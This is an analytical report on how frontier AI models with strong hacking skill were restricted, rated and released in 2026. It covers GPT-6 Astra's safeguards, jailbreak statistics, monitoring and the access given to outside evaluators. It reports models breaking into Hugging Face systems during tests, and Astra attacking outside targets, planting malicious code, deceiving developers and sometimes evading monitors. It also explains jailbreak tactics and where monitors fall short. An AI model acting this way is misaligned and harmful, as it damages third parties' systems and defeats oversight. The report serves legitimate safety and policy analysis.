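The government has good reasons to keep some of the tests secret. Developers could train their models to do well on known tests, and some of the tasks might help attackers. Neither reason applies to the procedure, so the government could publish who decides, how long they have and what kinds of evidence they consider. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, told Fortune (2026) that the decision to keep the framework private was "baffling".

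Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August to ask how it would classify models as security risks, which agencies would decide, whether independent experts would take part and how developers could appeal. They also warned that unpredictable restrictions could push customers towards Chinese models, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

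Companies had no good way to appeal in June. Anthropic could apply for export licences, go to court or negotiate, and it negotiated. The executive order creates no rights enforceable against the government, and a company that agrees to a voluntary request has no formal decision to challenge. On 23 June one of Anthropic's customers, Legion Legaltech, which used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, asked a federal court to strike down Commerce's order, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The government lifted the controls a week later, so customers regained access to the model without a ruling on whether Commerce could impose such controls again.

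The framework was still unpublished in October. In *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare analysis, Conner (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered or who could see its terms. It was also unclear whether developers could share covered models with foreign governments. That could affect the British government's AI Security Institute, which has tested several of these models.

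Adam Conner had made the case at greater length in August, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argued that the export controls on Anthropic serve as an implicit threat behind every later request. He also worried that a president could secretly favour one company over another, or give one political party early access to a model before an election. Conner presented these abuses as hypothetical and accepted that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

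"Licensing" is accurate for Anthropic, because the Commerce Department required it to get a licence. Whether the word also fits OpenAI's case depends on what would have happened if the company had refused. Anthropic's experience gave OpenAI reason to expect trouble, but there is no public evidence of an explicit threat.

### The bills in Congress

Conner and Anthropic both accept that the government should sometimes be able to stop a release. Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, subject to public disclosure, court review and possibly an override by Congress. Anthropic has called for a transparent, fair process that is set out in law and based on technical facts.

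By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None is law. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

Senator Adam Schiff, who had also signed the August letter, proposed the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. It would openly create the kind of licensing that the executive order disclaims. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so it could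 have settled the dispute, which lasted less than three weeks, only if Congress had passed it long before.

### The dispute over cryptography research

In early December the government sought to limit research as well as releases. The NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their work on cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages and payments, according to Digg's summary of a New York Times report. The agency wanted a small team to do any further work in coordination with it. The companies had already told the government about weaknesses they had found.

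In their joint statement of 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

A finding is harder to control than a hosted model, because a company cannot make a person forget a weakness or prevent another laboratory from discovering it. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser made a similar point in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), warning that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research.

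The NSA's request is complicated because the agency both protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones. Keeping a weakness secret might help it intercept foreign communications, but to protect American ones it must tell the people who maintain the affected systems, so that they can begin replacing the weak method.

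## GPT-6 Astra: releasing a model rated Critical for hacking ability

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated Critical in cybersecurity, the highest rating in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI planned to offer Astra to ordinary paying customers within days. In April, by contrast, Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from general release even though its own policy allowed one.

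### The Critical threshold

Under the framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of these conditions:

- **Zero-day exploits:** without human help, it can find flaws and develop working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems.
- **Complete attacks:** given only a general goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish.

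A hardened system is one whose owners have closed the easy ways in and added further layers of defence. The zero-day condition applies to "many" systems, so one successful attack on one browser would not meet it. The framework sets no minimum number.

### The evidence for the rating

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the set of 41 patched flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI gave full marks for a flaw if any of five attempts ended with Astra running code of its choice. OpenAI also suspected the score was inflated, because Astra could have read about these older flaws during training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used that.

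OpenAI therefore built a newer version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, with much less output, and it found and used two zero-days during the test. These results make memorisation an unlikely explanation for its skill. But both versions of the test start from a known flaw, while the zero-day condition requires a model to find its own.

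The expert assessments came closer to that condition. OpenAI's specialists asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They gave it the source code, ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents, and they could supervise it but not offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a browser attack that escaped the sandbox. The specialists then realised that their copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's defences, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public version. Astra also went from an ordinary user's account to full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

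Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models, ran its own tests before the launch. The table gives some of its results beside OpenAI's.

| Test | Run by | Task | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox Bench | OpenAI | Break into 22 software targets similar to parts of OpenAI's own systems | 10 | 1 |
| SRE-Bench | OpenAI | Work out what 262 compiled programs do, with four tries at each | 99.2% | 68.7% |
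| FrontierCyber | Irregular | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware (226 challenges) | 86 | 34 |
| CyScenarioBench | Irregular | Complete long attack scenarios (average success rate) | 59% | 27% |

Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest group, Elite. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model's success rate was 63% on Easy challenges, 30% on Medium and 39% on Hard. It did better on Hard than on Medium, so the labels are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model.

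The case for the rating was strong but incomplete. OpenAI described successful attacks on two hardened targets, which is not obviously "many", and the outside tester found none. OpenAI may have rated Astra cautiously, which is the better way to err because an unnecessary Critical rating causes some delay and extra checks.

The rating also doesn't show that Astra was uniquely dangerous. With safeguards removed, Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 scored somewhat higher than Astra on CyScenarioBench. If the test conditions were similar, those models were about as capable as Astra on long attacks, but Anthropic's policy has no equivalent rating.

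### Why a Critical model could be released

The rating describes what a model can do without safeguards, while the decision to release it depends on how much risk remains with safeguards in place. For a Critical model, unlike a High one, the framework requires sufficient safeguards during development as well as before release, because the model could do serious damage inside the company or escape its control before it is released.

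OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". OpenAI's leaders made the final decision, on the recommendation of an internal Safety Advisory Group that had a longer, confidential report on the safeguards. The public documents set no maximum for the remaining risk, so whether the safeguards reduced it "sufficiently" was a matter of judgement.

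This reasoning works only for a hosted model, where OpenAI can keep its safeguards in place. If OpenAI had published Astra's weights, the risk would have been close to the one the rating describes.

### The Hugging Face incident

Earlier in the summer, OpenAI models other than Astra had broken into Hugging Face's systems while attempting difficult tasks from ExploitGym, a test of exploit development. No malicious user was involved. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords and keys.

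OpenAI's later tests suggested that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. But testers often switch off such safeguards to measure what a model can do, so a developer cannot rely on them during development. OpenAI therefore required protection against both human misuse and harmful, unauthorised actions by the model before releasing Astra.

### From the warning to the release

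| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face incident | Paused some training for two weeks, including part of Astra's |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run that it had held back for longer |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient |
| 3 September | Released Astra to a limited set of organisations |

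OpenAI published its August warning the day after reaching that conclusion. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) described new controls, including isolated test environments, encryption of the model's weights and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

Twenty-seven days passed between the warning and the first release. OpenAI said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release by several weeks. Outsiders cannot measure the delay exactly because OpenAI had not announced a release date beforehand.

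The first customers were organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's programme of identity-checked access for security work. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise, and developers using the API, would follow "in the coming days". The Daybreak organisations began with the full public safeguards. This stage gave them a head start, but it could reveal little about misuse because it was short and vetted companies are unlikely attackers.

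At launch, the default version of GPT-6 Astra helped with defensive tasks such as reviewing code for security flaws but blocked exploit creation, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI reserved advanced security work for a small group of alpha testers and said that users in the Daybreak Blue tier would get access afterwards.

Astra completes far more of this work with Blue access. In OpenAI's tests, it completed 2.4% of requests for demonstration exploits under standard safeguards and 92% under Blue. For practice attacks, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. But at the end of November, nearly three months after the public got the model, most Blue users still had Astra only with its standard safeguards, even though OpenAI had already vetted them as defenders. OpenAI had not broken a promise, because it had given no date for widening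 access.

### What a 91.5% refusal rate means

OpenAI's most prominent figure for the safeguards was that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks (95% CI 88.4% to 94.4%), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol (95% CI 53.9% to 64.1%). Other AI models wrote the prompts and were told to get past earlier GPT models. The test used a fixed list of prompts and ran the model alone, without the classifiers and monitors that protect the public version.

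The comparison favours Astra because the prompts were designed to defeat its predecessors. Half of them also came from attackers that OpenAI had used to produce training data, so Astra may have been trained on similar ones. The other half came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training, which makes the result more convincing. Of the test's five categories, Astra did worst on hacking, whereas it refused at least 94.7% of the prompts in each of the biology and violence categories.

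An attacker can try again after a refusal. If each attempt has an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the model, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59%. The table adds two invented cases in which OpenAI's other safeguards stop some of the answers that the model should have refused to give.

| Attempts | Model alone | Other safeguards stop 50% | Other safeguards stop 95% |
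|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5% | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 59% | 35% | 4% |
| 20 | 83% | 58% | 8% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 99% | 35% |

If OpenAI banned each account after 20 attempts, an attacker in the last column would need about 12 accounts on average to get one forbidden answer. In the 50% column, two accounts would usually be enough. The value of a high refusal rate therefore depends heavily on the other safeguards and on how quickly OpenAI notices repeated attempts.

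Real attempts are not independent, which can help either attackers or defenders. Some prompts may work almost every time while others never work. Repeating a failed prompt may therefore achieve nothing, but anyone who learns a successful one can reuse it. The safeguards may also fail together. For example, a convincing story about authorised testing could get past both the model and the monitor that checks its answer, which would make the 95% figure much too optimistic.

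An attacker would also need far more than one forbidden answer to succeed. Astra needed many hours to build the browser exploit, and an attacker would have to keep the safeguards from intervening throughout. But splitting the job into harmless-looking pieces, as the spies did in 2025, might avoid refusals altogether. OpenAI extended its monitoring across conversations for accounts it considers high-risk, and Astra refuses a wider range of dual-use requests from those accounts.

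OpenAI also tested Astra against attackers that read its answers and adjusted their approach. Astra passed only if it gave no harmful help in any attempt. It did better than earlier models, though OpenAI again ran the test without the other safeguards.

Tests of the complete system are better evidence about the product customers use. Jailbreaks reported for earlier models, and systematic variations on them, produced no working exploits on ExploitBench. OpenAI also searched for new methods, found more jailbreaks that got help with exploit development, and added protections against them. Four private firms, which had more information about the safeguards than an ordinary user has, then looked for jailbreaks. They found none that both broke OpenAI's rules and left the model capable enough to do damage. OpenAI did not say how long the firms spent, and the jailbreaks it found itself suggest that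 others remain.

### Harmful actions that nobody requested

To test whether Astra would repeat the behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI planted an extra target near the real one in the hardest ExploitGym tasks, and this target also held the answer. The model was supposed to leave it alone, even after repeatedly failing at the real task. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its public safeguards off, attacked the extra target in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI cautioned that the test covered only two planted services and did not establish how Astra would behave elsewhere.

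Astra did worse in a different test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which simulated difficult hacking challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs. In some of those runs, it tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented identities to deceive the developers. When the instructions more clearly ruled out using the internet, it attacked outside targets in two of 500 runs. OpenAI published these findings at launch. On 28 September, AISI added that Astra attacked outside targets more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

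That finding is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of Astra as better aligned, meaning more likely to act as its developer and users intend. Astra may have learned to avoid targets that look like part of the test equipment without learning to leave strangers' systems alone. However, Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated, and AISI could not yet tell whether it would have acted the same way against real systems. Clear instructions greatly reduced the problem, but someone has to think to give them.

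OpenAI also added a monitor that reads Astra's reasoning and actions and can pause or end a task. The monitor runs alongside the task, so some harm can happen before it intervenes. It also cannot automatically pause certain API requests that carry no record of the conversation they belong to. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra's written reasoning was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol's to reveal misbehaviour, and that Astra could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to.

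### Interruptions and GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI warned before the launch that these checks would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work. They could affect long-running tasks and work with no obvious link to security. A user of ChatGPT or Codex may be able to review a paused action and continue, but a task sent through the API stops. A programmer who leaves an agent to update the online shop's code overnight through the API could find the update unfinished in the morning. OpenAI did not estimate how often this would happen, so the disruption to honest users is harder to judge than the gain in security.

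OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November and rated it Critical too. AISI tested a version of it from 10 to 13 November, before the launch, but published the results on 1 December, about two weeks after customers started using the model.

### The December network test

After Mythos Preview completed AISI's weakly defended practice network in April, the institute built harder ones. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. AISI worked on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the network had stronger security controls and that its designers had not deliberately left any route open.

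Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gave the results.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A twelfth run with GPT-6 Astra stopped because of an unrelated technical problem, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed and tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its simulated networks. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

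AISI considered the results consistent with the Critical rating for both models. The results fill a gap in OpenAI's September evidence, which had mostly concerned exploits for individual programs. In these tests, the models had to get through a whole network with no human help, which is much closer to the condition about complete attacks.

The test was still easier than a real attack in two ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. A real team would have had a median of about 15 hours to notice GPT-6.2 Astra. The error makes it uncertain how often the models would have succeeded from the intended starting point.

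AISI also switched off the models' hacking safeguards. The results therefore show what someone could do after getting past those safeguards completely, but do not measure how hard it would be to get past them. The low cost makes the safeguards more important, because $168 a run would deter few attackers. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that the progress of such models changes the risk calculation for every organisation.

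## Who checks a release decision

In most of these cases the developer made the release decision itself, under procedures it had written. Outsiders can test a model or read what the company publishes about it, but few have seen the evidence the company's leaders had when they decided.

### Who decides inside the two companies

Anthropic assesses catastrophic risk mainly through Risk Reports, which cover its publicly deployed models and some that only its staff use. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, Anthropic's experts write each report and collect criticism from colleagues and usually from trusted outsiders. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of applying the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and deployment plans can go ahead. Afterwards they share the decision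 with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body whose members have no financial stake in the company.

The board and the Trust have to approve a report themselves only when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by the risks that other companies' models already pose. The Trust can also request an outside review, and it approves the choice of reviewers. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report, and staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. Anthropic publishes a version that discloses each redaction.

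Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, not with each model. If it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks.

Anthropic has revised the policy three times since it withheld Mythos Preview, but it still has not added a threshold for hacking by users.

Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a committee of employees called the Safety Advisory Group first reviews the evidence about a model's abilities and safeguards. It then makes a recommendation, which the chief executive or a delegate can accept or reject. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision. OpenAI publishes the main test results in a system card.

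Both companies therefore leave the decision to an executive advised largely by subordinates. Their boards can intervene, but if they hear of an approval afterwards, they have to undo a plan already under way.

### When did the release of Mythos Preview begin?

Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview widely on 24 February 2026. Some Glasswing partners had used it for several weeks by 7 April, when Anthropic announced the model and published its analysis of the risks. A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, argues that the analysis probably came too late.

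Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) required the company to publish a discussion of how risks had changed when it chose to "publicly deploy" a significantly more capable model. It also required one within 30 days of the company determining that a model its staff were using could pose "significant risks above and beyond those posed by our public models".

The post's stronger argument concerns the partners. Anthropic's system card cited the public deployment rule to explain the 7 April analysis, even though ordinary customers could not use the model. If giving it to about 50 organisations counted as a public deployment, it is hard to see why giving it to companies such as Apple and Microsoft weeks earlier did not.

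One reader replied that "public deployment" naturally means that the public can use the model. On this view, Anthropic may have copied the passage from an earlier system card, or drafted it while still planning a general release. The post's author answered that the policy would then have no category for releasing a model to selected outsiders, as Anthropic had done. Another reader was tired of the defence that Anthropic had promised less than people thought. The discussion contains no reply from Anthropic.

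The argument about internal use is weaker. Anthropic published its analysis 42 days after staff began using the model, but the 30-day limit ran from the day the company determined that the model was in scope, and the policy didn't say when it had to determine this. If Anthropic did so on 8 March or later, it published in time. It may also have decided that the model was never in scope. In its analysis, Anthropic described the risk from misaligned behaviour as "very low, but higher than for previous models", which does not settle whether the increase was "significant". When the author asked Claude Opus 4.6, it answered that there was a strong case that Anthropic had broken the rule, but the author was less sure.

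The author considered the details unimportant in themselves, but thought that a company unable to follow its own checklist might also get harder decisions wrong. Anthropic has admitted small lapses before, reporting in 2024 that it had finished one round of tests three days late and run others without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.

The current policy is clearer about which risks bring an internal model into scope, naming serious misalignment and automated research. It still does not define "publicly deploy" or say when Anthropic must make its determination. The next Risk Report must discuss whether certain internal deployments still look reasonable. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. That reviewer could rule on a dispute like this one, but would first need a definition of "publicly deploy". The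 simplest definition would count the first use by anyone outside the company as public deployment, with a separate deadline for wide use by staff.

### What outside checkers can see, publish and stop

Outside testers have usually received a nearly finished model shortly before its launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo is one of several organisations that now test models from inside the companies that develop them.

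METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, had tried a limited version of this earlier in the year. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning.

In October Anthropic went further and gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. The METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors.

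On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will look for signs that models covertly work against their developer, and METR will study misbehaviour during one large training run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training.

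| Checker | What it can see | What it can publish | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Models before launch, sometimes with safeguards off | Its own results, sometimes after launch | Nothing |
| US government testers | Models and safeguards before launch | Little, since the tests in the August framework are classified | Nothing under the voluntary review, though the Commerce Department used export controls in June |
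| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors see | Its own assessments; Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories but has no veto | Nothing |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, over four months | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information | Nothing |
| METR at OpenAI | Versions of the model and records from one training run | Its findings, subject to redactions and delays | Nothing |
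| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Its findings, subject to redactions and delays | Nothing |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models in training | Some findings, though it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Nothing |

A checker that cannot veto a release can still embarrass the company if it can report what it was not allowed to see. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of Apollo's agreement with OpenAI. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

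Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the four choices but argued that the terms fell short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. He thought Goodfire's role looked like contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, which Goodfire had turned down. The refusal suggests some independence, but if Goodfire may one day be for sale, it has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI as a possible buyer.

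METR's independence is also in dispute. Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not, because METR had too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. METR had itself disclosed these ties and said that it shared a research centre with staff from some AI companies. A month after Gyges wrote, Anthropic announced the terms, in which it gave up a veto over publication. This answers part of the criticism, but Anthropic can still end the arrangement.

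Anthropic's formal rules for reviewing Risk Reports exclude reviewers with a financial interest in the company or a family, romantic or household tie to anyone there, but they don't exclude reviewers with ordinary friendships there. The company is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which helps businesses adopt AI and so benefits when they trust it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

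OpenAI's first four assessments concern how models behave during training and internal use. None was announced as a review of who should get Daybreak access, or of whether the safeguards against human attackers justified selling Astra to the public.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Companies' voluntary frameworks helped shape the law, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. By the time developers deploy a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The state does not approve releases, but a violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million.

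SB 53 defines when deployment begins more clearly than Anthropic's policy does. Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Giving partners access to Mythos Preview to secure their own software would seem to count as deployment, although Anthropic could argue that the early weeks were mainly an evaluation. A separate rule for internal use requires large developers to send summaries of their risk assessments to the state, by default every three months.

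The law covers only some cyberattacks. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, if they could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An attack in which a criminal directs the model step by step may not qualify. Anthropic's policy defines catastrophic risk more broadly, and the company addresses the legal definitions in separate compliance documents.

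In the European Union, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, keep technical documentation and report serious incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the accompanying voluntary code of practice. The code requires signatories to assess several risks, including offensive hacking, so Anthropic has accepted a duty that is not in its own policy.

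Before placing each such model on the EU market, signatories also send the Commission's AI Office a report that includes their reasons for going ahead. A company places a model on the market when it first supplies it there commercially, even if only to a few customers. Purely internal use is generally outside the Act, although under the code signatories do some risk assessment during development. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model and require a company to restrict or withdraw it, which none of the checkers in the table can do.

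### Comparing a decision with the evidence behind it

METR has reviewed one of Anthropic's judgements, about how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic showed it a private version of the August 2026 Risk Report and other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then.

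The public report sounded more certain than the private one, a difference nobody could have found from the public report alone. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that the public version described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

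Readers still have to take much of METR's work on trust. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team spent 11 weeks on a wider study of the speed-up and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. When the chair of a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, declined to supply the missing material and accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify.

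Reviews have also come late. METR (2026) published its review of the February Risk Report in May. The review covered Opus 4.6 and weaker models, but partners had already had Mythos Preview for more than a month. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had seen five passages missing from the public report and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and had received answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic then planned changes to its public report, so even a late review could lead to corrections. The current policy asks for comments within 30 days when an outside review is compulsory. A review is compulsory only if the Trust requests one, or if Anthropic itself concludes that a model has crossed the automated research threshold and the public report is heavily redacted.

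There is no comparable public review of the decisions to withhold Mythos Preview, sell Fable 5 or release Astra. The UK institute's tests provide evidence of what the models could do, but a reviewer would also need dated records of what company leaders knew about the safeguards and which alternatives they rejected. METR's staff at Anthropic may be able to see such records. For Astra, a reviewer would start with the Safety Advisory Group's confidential report. The AI Office can demand documents like these for models on the European market, but it must protect trade secrets, so the public might learn little of what it finds.

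## Whether a restricted period gives defenders a lasting advantage

Anthropic justified withholding Mythos Preview mainly by the head start it would give defenders. That argument needs four things to be true:

- Defenders get an ability that attackers lack.
- They use it to find the flaws that attackers would otherwise exploit.
- Fixes reach users before attackers have an equal model.
- Until then, the restriction keeps attackers out.

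Anthropic also predicted that in the long run, once the software industry has adapted, language models will help defenders more than attackers, because defenders can use them to fix bugs before new code ships. It accepted that attackers might gain in the short term if developers released such models carelessly. On this view, the restriction only has to protect the industry during a dangerous transition. The prediction is plausible for new code but less convincing for a hospital scanner or factory controller that nobody has updated for ten years.

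### Choosing which defenders go first

Policy researchers developed a strategy called differential access in 2025, before any developer had restricted a model like Mythos Preview. It is meant to help defenders benefit more than attackers from AI hacking skill. A developer first rates a model by its highest score in any area, on a scale from no security skill to the skill of a well-resourced state. The developer then promotes access to weak models, manages access to stronger ones through tiers, and denies access to the most dangerous models by default, with exceptions for a few defenders.

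The strategy ranks defenders by criticality and maturity. Criticality is how much other people depend on an organisation, and maturity is how well it protects itself and how readily it can use AI tools.

| Group | Criticality | Maturity | Examples | Reason for its place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keystone defenders (first priority) | High | High | Makers of operating systems, cloud providers, large security firms | One fix protects a great many users, and good security makes the access harder to steal |
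| Low-maturity critical actors (first priority) | High | Low | Many power and water companies | An attack could endanger the public, but they need help to use the model safely |
| Force multipliers (second priority) | Low | High | Security researchers | They can quickly find flaws in software that others rely on |

In a sample scheme, keystone defenders get the model with minimal safeguards. Smaller trusted firms can use it to build demonstration exploits but cannot get a detailed plan for attacking a named target, and everyone else gets it with the ordinary safeguards. The tiers that OpenAI and Anthropic offered by late 2026 are much like these.

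Glasswing's launch partners were mostly keystone defenders, and power, water and healthcare companies did not join in large numbers until June. Starting with keystone defenders makes sense if the defenders' lead is short, since a fix by Microsoft or Apple reaches more people than a fix by a water company. But the water company may run specialised software that Microsoft never sees. Giving keystone defenders access first also places the model with the companies that foreign spies most want to break into.

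### Do weaker models find the same flaws?

If public models could already find the flaws that Mythos Preview found, early access gave defenders little advantage over attackers. Three security companies tested whether public models could do this, using flaws that Anthropic had described in April.

Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that the company AISLE gave eight small or cheap models only the function containing a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, with some context about what the function did. All eight found the flaw, including a model that cost 11 cents per million tokens. On a 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw that depends on a subtle arithmetic error, one model reconstructed the whole problem, several got part of it, and one labelled the code safe.

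Locating the right function among thousands is a large part of finding a flaw, and AISLE had done that part for the models. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reports a test in which five public models were each given the whole file eight times. None fully explained either flaw, and Claude Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw every time. When Semgrep supplied only the relevant function, Opus 4.6 fully explained that flaw in one of eight attempts and explained most of it in the other seven.

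A better procedure closed much of this gap. In Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models*, Opus 4.6 reviewed the code in chunks using a standard workflow and found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 never found it. Both models found the FreeBSD flaw every time but only partly reproduced Anthropic's findings in wolfSSL and the video software FFmpeg.

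False alarms are a greater weakness of the small models. After a reader's challenge, AISLE showed six of them the corrected FreeBSD function three times each. Only one model recognised every time that the flaw was gone, and three reported a vulnerability every time. A maintainer who got reports from those three would soon stop reading them. Fort replies that the software and people around a model can filter out such errors, so companies can run cheap models over all their code instead of running an expensive one over a small part of it. AISLE has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells such a system, but its later record on curl gives the claim some support.

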